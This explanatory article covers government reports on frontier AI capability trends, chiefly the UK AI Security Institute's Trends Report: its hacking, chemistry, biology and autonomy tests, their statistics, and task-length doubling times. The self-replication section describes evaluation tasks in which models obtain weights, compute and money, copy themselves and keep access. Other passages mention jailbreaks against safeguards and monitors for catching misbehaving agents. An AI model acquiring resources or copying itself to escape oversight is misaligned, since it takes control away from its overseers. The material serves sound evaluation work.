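# Government Reports on Trends in Frontier AI Capabilities

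## What government trend reports are and where they come from

A government trend report on frontier AI pools a state testing body's results on many AI models and shows how those results have changed over time. The main example is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside a government department. AISI began testing advanced models in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by the time of the report. The models date from 2022 to October 2025, so the oldest points on AISI's charts come from tests it ran on models that were already public.

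Most of the tests cover things that would worry a security service if a model did them or helped a person do them. AISI tests hacking skill (which it calls cyber), knowledge and laboratory help in chemistry and biology, and autonomy, meaning the ability to complete software work or simplified AI research without a person guiding each step. Under "loss of control", it tracks abilities that could help a model evade human oversight, such as copying itself onto new computers. The remaining chapters cover the safeguards companies put around their models, effects on society such as political persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots, and the gap between models that anyone can download and models that companies keep to themselves.

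### AISI and its access to models

The UK government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed the name in February 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Adam Beaumont (2025), linked the new name to a more focused remit. AISI is not a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, only to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards. It has over 100 technical staff, some of them former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI's website places it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but this may be out of date, because by November 2026 the House of Commons had a Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that examines a department of the same name (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

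AISI needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model. The developer lets AISI's staff send text to the model and receive its replies, while the model stays on the company's computers. AISI sometimes gets this access before the public does, and sometimes to a version with different safeguards from the public one. Fine-tuning, which means retraining the model on chosen examples, is one way to find out what a determined user could make it do, but AISI often cannot do this. Access depends on goodwill and agreements. Beaumont mentions memoranda between the UK government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all with commitments to work with AISI, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind. The Commons committee lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among the gaps in British policy.

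### How a test works, and the terms that go with it

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. A frontier model from 2023 would look weak beside almost any leading model from 2025. AISI mainly studies large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and produce text in reply. It picks those that represent the frontier and that people are most likely to use where the stakes are high. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do.

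In a "capture the flag" hacking exercise, testers set up a computer system with a weakness and place a short piece of text, the flag, where only a successful intruder could reach it. A language model on its own can only write, so the testers add software, called a scaffold, that passes the model's commands to a real machine, returns the machine's output to the model, and repeats this until the model finds the flag or reaches a limit. A model that works through many steps in this way is called an agent. Scaffolds vary a good deal in quality, and the same model can score higher with a better one, which may offer more tools, clearer instructions, or a way to break a long job into parts.

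Testers choose the point at which a model "runs out of room." Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may use in one attempt. In its May 2026 follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI capped short hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results from different dates comparable. It acknowledged that this limit was low, and it allowed up to 100 million tokens for its larger simulated networks. An agent that fails within a small budget might succeed within a larger one, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the cap.

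The version of a model being tested can also vary. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, as they train and revise a model, and two checkpoints with the same product name may perform differently. AISI's charts plot each model by its first release date, even though AISI tested later checkpoints of some models from before 2025. If the later checkpoint was better, the chart makes the old model look stronger than it was at release and makes progress since then look slower than it was. AISI acknowledges this possible error.

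Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A developer may train the model to refuse, run a second model that watches the conversation and blocks dangerous answers, or find and ban malicious users. Safeguards complicate tests of ability because a model can score zero either by refusing a task or by failing it. AISI's specialists also test the safeguards themselves by attacking them and recording how long it takes to find a jailbreak, a technique that gets round the protections.

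How well safeguards hold depends partly on who has the model's weights. These weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and can therefore easily strip out its safeguards. People can use a closed model only through its developer, who can monitor use and fix weaknesses. "Open-source" strictly means more than "open-weight", since it also covers the code and training data. The Trends Report mostly uses "open-source" in its comparisons, while the later AISI post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the more exact "open-weight".

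AISI's cheapest tests are those that a computer can mark. They include hacking exercises with a flag and sets of chemistry and biology questions, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. AISI also had people with doctorates or equivalent experience answer the chemistry and biology questions, and uses their scores as an expert baseline. Long-form tasks require an extended piece of work, such as written instructions for a laboratory procedure, which AISI marks on a ten-point scale for whether the procedure could succeed. Agent tasks put the model into an open-ended environment. The most demanding agent tasks in the Trends Report are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must combine the steps of a whole attack.

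Other studies involve people as subjects or as adversaries. In an uplift study, AISI gives one group of volunteers a language model and another group only the internet, then compares how well each does at a task such as planning an experiment. Impact studies examine how a model affects its users, including whether it shifts their political opinions or makes them dependent on it. Specialists also attack safeguards by hand. AISI did not apply every method to every topic, and it did not include the results of every method in the Trends Report.

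### What an aggregate trend is

An aggregate capability trend describes how scores on the same tests change with release date across a series of models. It is given as a line or a rate for the whole series, not for any one product. The tests, scaffold and token budget have to stay the same, or close to it. Otherwise the line mixes progress in the models with changes in the difficulty of the questions or in the test setup.

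The most common form of trend in AISI's charts is the best-so-far line, a stepped line showing the highest score any model had reached by each date. If three models come out in January, April and September and score 20%, 15% and 35% on the same tasks, the line starts at 20% in January, stays there in April because the new score is lower, and jumps to 35% in September. The line can never fall. It shows what the best available model could do, which matters most to somebody worried about misuse, but not how the typical model performs. A trend can also be a rate, such as how many months it takes for the length of task that models can complete to double, or a lag, the number of months before an open-weight model matches a closed one.

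By this standard, a fair part of the Trends Report is not about trends. The survey of how many people in the UK turn to chatbots for emotional support is a single measurement. The best-known finding on safeguards compares two unnamed systems released six months apart, the second of which took about 40 times as much expert effort to break. Two chosen systems are too few to show a trend when safeguards vary so much between systems, but the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents the result as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". AISI itself is more careful and notes that some very recent systems still gave way to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that safeguard progress can look rapid or slight depending on which systems and types of misuse are measured.

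Some of the qualifying trends rely partly on sources outside AISI. To measure the gap between open and closed models, its staff used the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company, and task-length measurements from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For one chart on scaffolds, they used SWE-bench, a public set of software problems. The rest of the evidence comes mainly from private tests.

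AISI also writes a different kind of document, the test report on a single model, which names the model tested. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes how those OpenAI models did on one cyber range with their cyber safeguards switched off. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST, assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives CAISI's full name as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but by October AISI was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reports like these help someone who must decide about one product now. They show a trend only when someone compares enough of them and checks that the test conditions match.

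The Trends Report also differs from public leaderboards, which rank named products and on which companies advertise their places. AISI states that it does not intend to benchmark or compare specific models or developers, and it does not name either on its charts.

AISI also asks readers not to treat its Trends Report as a forecast, but it comes close to encouraging them to extend the trends. In the introduction, it says it is plausible that the trend will lead within years to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks. In a companion post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI grants that the trends may not continue but adds that "we must take seriously the possibility that they will". AISI can reasonably hold both positions, because a trend line shows what happened while computing power, data and training methods were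 all improving. A forecast would need a separate argument about how long each of those can keep improving, which the report does not offer.

The distinction between capability and risk is the hardest to keep in mind. The UK government says the findings are the results of controlled tests, not an assessment of real-world AI risks. If a model can break into a practice network, whether that endangers anybody depends on whether attackers can get the model to cooperate, what it costs them, how well real targets defend themselves, and how much the model adds to what attackers could already do. AISI's tests, especially its work on safeguards, address some of these questions, but a rising success rate does not answer them.

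### Why AISI published, and what has followed

For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its list of posts shows a first technical post in May 2024, with a snapshot of results on several leading models, followed by two joint tests with its US counterpart, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. These posts did not give readers outside government enough information to tell how fast AI capabilities were advancing. AISI said it changed course because AI was developing so quickly, and argued that the public needs accessible evidence to cope with the changes that may follow.

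The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives a longer list of reasons for the report, including transparency, public understanding and trust, and highlighting the institute's "world‑leading technical work". The report is therefore partly promotional, which is a reason to rely on AISI's own text and appendix over the official summaries. The factsheet adds that the findings will inform policy decisions, although the press release of the same day says the report is not meant to make policy recommendations. These statements are compatible, since evidence can inform a decision without recommending one, but ministers evidently expected the findings to have some influence on policy.

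AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, and the government announced that the report was "becoming a regular publication", but neither said how often. No second edition had appeared by early December 2026. AISI's list of posts on 25 November included none, and a week later the banner on its website still linked to the first.

Narrower publications followed instead, each on one subject. In May 2026 AISI returned to the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, and in July to the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. AISI names models in both posts, which it had declined to do in December 2025. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, examines how readily a monitor can catch an AI agent that does something undesirable.

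## Success rates and expert comparisons over time

The simplest way to measure progress is to give every model the same tasks and record how often each one succeeds. AISI runs a model on each task ten times, because a language model's output is partly random and it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a model succeeds 0, 3, 7 and 10 times on the four tasks of a made-up test, its task scores are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, which AISI averages to get 50%. AISI plots that average at the date when the developer first released the model, even if it tested the model a year later. After doing this for many models, it draws the best-so-far line through the record scores.

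Two models with the same average success rate of 50% can behave quite differently. One might solve half the tasks every time and never solve the rest, while the other solves every task half the time. With five attempts per task, the second model would be expected to solve about 97% of the tasks at least once, but the first would still solve only half. AISI's average estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That is fine for comparing models, but attackers can usually try again, so it is also useful for assessing the risk they pose to know how many of the tasks a model can solve at all.

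Most of the figures that follow are a record of December 2025, and later models have already passed some of them.

### Hacking tasks

AISI sorts its short hacking tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need to complete them. A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has some technical background but little or no knowledge of security. An apprentice has worked in security for one to three years. A practitioner has three to ten years of experience, or specialises in one part of the field, such as developing ransomware. An expert has at least ten years of experience and knows several areas deeply. The Trends Report defines apprentices inconsistently, giving them under one year of experience in its summary and one to three years in its glossary. AISI used one to three years again in its July 2026 post on open-weight models, so that is probably the definition it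 intends.

These levels describe the expertise a task requires, not how well people with that expertise scored on it. A 50% success rate on apprentice-level tasks therefore doesn't show how a model compares with real apprentices, who might solve 40% of the tasks or 90%. In one chart heading in the PDF edition of the Trends Report, AISI says that models perform cyber tasks "as well as technical non-experts", but the chart shows no human scores.

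In late 2023 the best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. The rate was just over 10% in early 2024, passed 20% in the last quarter of that year and reached 50% in the third quarter of 2025. AISI thinks the likely explanation for the rise is that better scaffolds and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, reinforced each other.

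In the second quarter of 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time, 18 are non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and only 8 expert. A single success is a low bar, because ten attempts at each of the eight expert tasks make 80 attempts, and a model with a 1% chance on each attempt would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. The first success was a sign that expert tasks were no longer out of reach, but it is weak evidence of how well the model could do them.

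AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the Anthropic model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The two results are not directly comparable, because AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the 2.5 million cap on its older tests. Even so, the larger budget alone probably does not explain an increase from zero to 73% in a year. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had also solved AISI's hardest cyber range.

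### How much of a rise could be luck

Many of AISI's charts have error bars that extend one standard error above and below the score. The standard error is s/√n, where n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the task scores, which measures their spread. In the made-up test, the scores 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 average 0.5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 0.58. Dividing by three (one less than the number of tasks) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.44. Dividing that by √4 gives a standard error of 0.22, so the model's score is 50%, plus or minus 22 percentage points.

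The formula behind the 22-point error bar treats the four tasks as a random draw from a large pool of similar tasks, and estimates how far the score might move if AISI drew four others. Most of the error bar comes from the choice of tasks, because running the same four again would change the score much less. If the model's true chances of solving them are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, for example, only the middle two add randomness, enough to move the average by about 5 points.

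All the models face the same tasks, however, so they should be compared task by task. Suppose a newer model scores 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 on the made-up test. Its average is 62.5%, plus or minus 21 points, and its error bar overlaps most of the older model's, which could make the two look indistinguishable. But the newer model did better on three tasks and equally well on the fourth. Its average improvement is 12.5 points, with a standard error of only about 5, because comparing scores on the same task cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks. Readers of the Trends Report cannot do this calculation from its charts, which show averages but no scores for individual tasks.

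Because every model is given the same tasks, a flaw in the tasks can affect every score. If AISI's apprentice-level tasks are easier than the work they represent, all the models will score too high, and no point on the trend line will look out of place. Repeating the tests would not fix this. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but a model that is good at one kind of hacking problem will tend to solve several tasks of that kind, so 25 tasks may provide less evidence than 25 unrelated ones would. In 2025 AISI released HiBayES, a statistical tool for test results with this kind of layered structure, but it generally used the simple formula for the Trends Report.

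If scores varied as much as in the made-up test, the standard error would be about 9 points for 25 apprentice-level tasks and about 16 points for 8 expert-level tasks. The rise from 9% to 50% on apprentice-level tasks is much too large to be due to chance. A difference of a few points between neighbouring models may well be due to chance, and AISI warns against reading much into small differences.

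The Trends Report's error bars show one standard error, while the UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 uses 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as long for the same data. Shorter bars in the Trends Report therefore don't necessarily mean that its estimates are more precise.

The best-so-far line also has an upward bias that error bars do not correct. Suppose ten equally capable models each make 250 attempts, ten at each of 25 tasks, with a 50% chance of success every time. Their scores will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 250), or 3.2 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 55%. If the models were released one after another, the best-so-far line would probably rise by about five points even though no model was more capable than the last.

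Five points is close to the worst case for that number of models and attempts. Real models solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and such tasks add little scatter. But the bias grows with more models and with fewer attempts per model. In its April 2026 charts for the two easier levels, AISI used ten attempts per task for models up to Claude 4 Opus and five from GPT-5 onwards. With 125 attempts instead of 250, the expected top score among ten equal models is about 57%. AISI has since released optstop, a tool that runs more attempts where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise, which is a better use of the same money.

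A lucky record also stays on the chart until another model beats it. A later model that is really two points better than the lucky one, but gets an average score for its ability, can leave the line unchanged. The line can therefore jump too early and then stay flat for too long, so the timing of small steps is less reliable than the total rise.

In *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, instead averages the success rates of the most capable models available at each date on a fixed set of private tasks. Averaging reduces the effect of one lucky score, but it understates what the best model can do and depends on which models Irregular counts as the most capable. Like AISI's results, Irregular's show improvement, with steady gains on easy and medium tasks over 18 months. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber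 tasks*, by AISI and Irregular, reports that success on Irregular's hard tasks had risen from almost zero to roughly 60% by March 2026. The two organisations found the same trend using separate private tests, which is better evidence than a longer error bar calculation on either test.

### Comparisons with experts in biology and chemistry

AISI compares models with experts on biology and chemistry questions that it wrote to be difficult. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI divides each model's score by the experts' score, so 1.0 on its chart means a model did as well as the experts.

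In 2022 the models scored about 0.6 times the expert baseline of 38% on biology, or around 23%. They passed the experts on biology in the first quarter of 2024 and on chemistry in the third. By 2025 the best model had reached 1.6 times the baseline on biology, which AISI describes as 60% above it. This is a score of about 61%, so the model still lost about four marks in ten.

The size of a lead also depends on how well the experts did. Chemistry experts scored 48%, so a model with a perfect score would beat them by 108%. Biology experts scored lower, so a model could beat them by up to 163%. A model that scored 61% on both tests would be 60% ahead in biology and 27% ahead in chemistry. The table applies the same calculation to AISI's other question sets with expert baselines.

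| Questions | Experts' score | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 38% | 163% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 108% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | 127% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | 163% |
| Troubleshooting from images, task A | 42% | 138% |
| Troubleshooting from images, task B | 48% | 108% |
| Troubleshooting from images, task C | 64% | 56% |

The experts' score depends on several decisions about how they are tested. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, lists them as how much expertise the people should have, whether they may use the internet, how much time they get, and whether anyone rewards them for doing well or checks that they are paying attention. If more time had raised the biologists' score from 38% to 50%, the model's 61% would be 22% higher than theirs instead of 60% higher. The experts' score would have to rise by more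 than half to match the model's, so it is fairly safe to say that the best model beat this group on this test, but the size of its lead is much less certain. The baseline is also an average for the group, whereas a scientist with a hard question about a virus would ask a virologist, who might score higher.

Marking adds another uncertainty. Because the questions are open-ended, AISI uses language models to judge answers against marking guides written by specialists. In 2024 it said that it calibrates such judges against human experts' scores, and in the Trends Report it says that checking their quality remains a significant focus. If the judges slightly favour the long, orderly answers that models tend to write, the models' measured lead over people would be too large.

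The troubleshooting questions are about experiments that have gone wrong, and some require a lot of practical experience. The first model to beat the experts at these appeared in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested could do so. The best model scored a little over 80% of the available marks, almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%.

AISI also tested whether models could troubleshoot from images, such as a photograph of bacterial colonies in a dish. Someone new to laboratory work would often find it easier to photograph a problem than to describe it. AISI ran each of these tasks 20 times per model. The models did worse than the experts until the second quarter of 2025, when one model passed the expert baseline on two of the task types.

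Laboratory protocols, or step-by-step instructions for a procedure, are harder to grade than short answers. A language-model judge, supported by two grading models, scores them on AISI's ten-point scale. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks at least one component the procedure needs to work. The tests cover one task each in bacteriology, virology and chemistry, and models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI had some protocols tried in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. This scale is a more reliable measure than a ratio to an expert's score, because the meaning of a 5 doesn't depend on who else takes the test.

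AISI also reports a study of whether people without a scientific background can write better protocols with a model's help. Those who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure in virology, compared with those who had only the internet, with a wide confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet-only group wrote a feasible protocol, for example, the success rate with a model would be 54%, with a confidence interval of 41% to 66%. This is still a large effect, and it is better evidence about misuse than any test of a model on its own. But AISI reports only a single result, so the study does not show whether the help is growing.

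AISI also says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. The extra consultation may have helped, or the most motivated novices may have asked more questions and would have done better anyway.

Models did worse when AISI asked them to design a whole plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering). By 2025 they fetched the right sequences from an online database every time if AISI gave them the database keys, and they were getting better at working out for themselves which sequences they needed. They still struggled with the complete design, and sometimes joined the sequences in the wrong order. A model can therefore beat PhD holders at answering questions about experiments but fail at a routine task with several steps.

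### Self-replication tasks

AISI applies the same success-rate method to a more speculative danger, that a model might copy itself to other computers and keep running there without permission. It built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills this would take, and uses 11 of them in the Trends Report. They cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and staying there. RepliBench's tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

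The best model from early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts, and by summer 2025 two frontier models had succeeded in more than 60%. With only 11 tasks and the same spread of scores as before, the standard error would be about 13 points, which is small compared with the 55-point rise. More importantly, the 11 tasks are a selection, and their average success rate is not the chance of completing the whole sequence. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, its chance of passing all four would be 13%.

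AISI found that the best models did well at the early steps of self-replication, such as obtaining money and computing power, and badly at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access. The later steps would matter most for an escape, but the 60% average success rate on RepliBench comes mostly from the early ones, so it overstates models' ability to escape. The tasks are also simplified versions of real ones, with no one trying to stop the model. AISI says that success on RepliBench does not guarantee success in a real setting, and it had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without being told to.

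AISI measures autonomy in ordinary work mainly by the length of the tasks models can complete. It reports that models finished over 40% of hour-long software tasks by mid-2025, and that the length of the hacking tasks they could complete was doubling about every eight months.

### Two reasons the line may be too flat or too low

AISI acknowledges two biases in its charts. One can make progress look slower than it was, because AISI plots later checkpoints of some pre-2025 models at the models' original release dates. Suppose a model scored 5% at its release in March 2023, but AISI tested a revised version from that November, which scored 9%. AISI would plot the 9% at March 2023. If the best model of September 2025 scored 50%, the chart would show a rise of 41 points over 30 months, when the true rise was 45.

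The error is small in points but large as a multiple, since a tenfold improvement becomes less than a sixfold one. It affects only the early part of the line. It also depends on the later version being better, which is likely but not certain, because developers sometimes make a model worse at one thing while improving it at another.

The other bias affects the level and comes from limited elicitation. Elicitation is the testers' term for drawing out what a model can do. AISI often cannot fine-tune the models, does not give them as much computing power as they could use, and does not always build a special scaffold for each one.

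To measure how much a scaffold affects performance, AISI used one leading model throughout and spent two weeks improving the scaffold it used with that model on hacking tasks. It rewrote the model's instructions, improved the tool the model uses to type commands, and changed how the agent handles long jobs. It then compared the new scaffold with its previous best, with 15 attempts per task for one and 10 for the other, and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The success rate rose by 9.8 percentage points. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that AISI's unoptimised scaffold needed.

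The gain may not fully carry over to new tasks. AISI says in the main text that the improvement was on its "development set", but in the chart caption it says that it did the tuning on "a separate development task set". If it measured the gain on the tasks it had used for tuning, some of the ten points may come from tricks that suit those tasks. AISI warned about this problem in 2024 and said that it keeps tuning and testing tasks separate. The problem is less of a concern for the reduction in tokens, although that result also comes from one model.

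On SWE-bench, a public set of software problems, AISI compared the strongest model in a very simple scaffold with the strongest agent anyone had built. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and new models in a simple scaffold did not match the best agents of the previous generation. By the time of the Trends Report, the gap was narrowing. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, whether developers had not yet built good ones for the newest models, or whether the problems had become too easy.

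Failures unrelated to ability also lower scores. AISI staff examined 6,390 agent transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found cases in which the model refused the task or the tools failed.

Low effort in testing also distorts the measured pace of progress if new models gain more from extra effort than old ones. If a better set-up would add ten points to every model's score, the trend line is ten points too low but its slope is right. Evidence from after the Trends Report suggests that the newest models do gain more, at least from tokens. In its March 2026 work with Irregular, AISI found that the gains from raising the token budget used to level off quickly, but that this had changed for frontier models since November 2025. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget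 added roughly the same number of points, so the last few points are expensive. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but a proper test needs many tasks and many repeats.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, extends this to other kinds of work, including software engineering and mathematics. AISI staff argue that a score is only a lower bound if performance is still rising with the budget. METR (2026) similarly accepts a raw score if spending more hardly changes it, but not if extra spending brings large returns. By that standard, the December 2025 success rates are more reliable than a score under the same cap would be today, because most of the models tested came out before the change that AISI dates to November 2025.

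Better testing can also bias the trend in the opposite direction. If AISI tested 2023 models with 2023 scaffolds and 2025 models with 2025 scaffolds, some of the rise is due to its engineers' improvements to the scaffolds. The ten points gained from two weeks of tuning equal about a quarter of the 41-point rise on apprentice-level hacking tasks. Rerunning a few older models with the current scaffold would show how much of the rise is due to the models, and would cost AISI far less than testing a new model.

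## Task length and doubling times

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks behind it, and it cannot rise above 100%. In 2025 METR proposed a measure called the time horizon, which avoids some of these limits. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated chance of success, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half its attempts at tasks that take a specialist an hour, and does better on shorter ones.

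A one-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human specialist an hour. The model may need only a few minutes, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A long horizon therefore measures how hard the tasks are, and does not mean that a model worked unattended for that long.

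### How the method works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out METR's method. The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and security, that take a professional between one second and 30 hours. They hired skilled people, timed them on most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of 20 and 80 minutes is 40 minutes, while the ordinary average is 50. The researchers estimated times for 21 tasks that had no human time.

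Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running from 1 down to 0, drawn against the logarithm of task length. The number h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. The number β sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success level:

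horizon at success level p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the part in the first brackets is 1/4, so the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A small made-up case shows the fit at work. A model makes ten attempts at tasks of each of four lengths, with these results:

| Task length | Successes out of 10 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 9 | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 7 | 68% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 32% |
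| 8 hours | 1 | 9% |

The values that make these results most probable are h = 60 minutes and β = 1.09. The 50% horizon is therefore one hour, although none of the tasks takes an hour, and the 80% horizon is 60 × (1/4)^(1/1.09), or about 17 minutes. A model with the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve (β = 0.7) would have an 80% horizon of 8 minutes. In METR's original data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

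The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve, which is a straight line once the horizons are in logarithms:

log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by b. If three record-setting models come out six months apart with horizons of 10, 20 and 80 minutes, the best-fit line rises by a quarter of a doubling each month, so the doubling time is four months. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to models from 2019 to early 2025. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). At 80% success, the doubling time was 204 days.

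### AISI's estimates

AISI grouped the well-defined software tasks in its autonomy tests by how long experts estimated a person would need, and plotted the success rate for each group rather than fitting a time horizon. On tasks of an hour or more, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and over 40% of the time by mid-2025.

For hacking, AISI adopted METR's method. In the Trends Report, the 50% horizon on its cyber tasks rose from under ten minutes at the start of 2023 to over an hour by the middle of 2025. AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, so the horizon may have grown faster. The report's summary says that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months", which is imprecise because the measure that doubled was the length of hacking tasks. A success rate cannot keep doubling, and AISI's chemistry and biology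 results include no doubling time of this kind.

In May 2026 AISI published a shorter doubling time, which it had calculated internally in February. The 80% horizon on its narrow cyber suite, a set of short self-contained hacking tasks, had doubled every 4.7 months since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. A doubling time of D months means the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) each year, which is 2.8 for eight months and 5.9 for 4.7 months. Over two years, the horizon would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

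AISI described the drop in its estimated doubling time from eight months to 4.7 as an acceleration, but the two estimates cover different periods. The eight-month estimate, from the Trends Report, uses data going back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024. If progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, the estimate that starts in 2023 would give a longer doubling time because it includes the slower period. Progress therefore likely did accelerate, but probably around the end of 2024 rather than between November 2025 and February 2026, when AISI made the two estimates. AISI could have settled this by fitting both periods to one set of models and tasks, but it published no such comparison.

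Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in AISI's tests. A rough extrapolation from that result gives a model released in April 2026 a horizon of about 28 minutes if the horizon doubled every eight months, and about 42 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the suite's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. If its 80% horizon was at least eight hours, it was more than a year ahead of the faster trend. AISI did not know whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

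### Reading "16 minutes at 80%"

A time horizon estimate applies only under specific conditions. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with AISI's simple scaffold and up to 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed on 80% of its attempts at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in the narrow suite.

The 80% success rate is an average, so it can combine tasks that the model nearly always passes with others that it nearly always fails. METR's page gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

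The 16-minute figure is for 80% success, whereas the Trends Report used 50% success when it found that the best models had passed an hour by mid-2025. If AISI's curves are about as steep as METR's were, with the 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% one, Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon would be between 64 and 96 minutes. A reader who compares "over an hour" in December with "16 minutes" in May could easily conclude that capabilities had fallen when they had risen.

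The time an expert needs also depends on how well they know the project. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, such as a freelance contractor on the first day. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained a body of code to fix the same problems. A security specialist who already knows a system might need far less than 16 minutes for a task that AISI rates at 16 minutes.

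### How firm the numbers are

Errors that shift every model's time horizon by a similar factor hardly affect the doubling time. If every task takes half as long as AISI estimates, every horizon is also half as long, but horizons still double in the same number of months. Errors that grow or shrink along the trend line do change the doubling time.

AISI caps token use at 2.5 million because, without a cap, the newest models succeed too often for a time horizon to be calculated. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the safety research company Lyptus Research. In that study, raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens lengthened the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which equals about ten months of progress on Lyptus's own trend. Since the newest models seem to gain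 more from extra tokens than older ones did, a fixed cap probably makes the measured doubling time too long.

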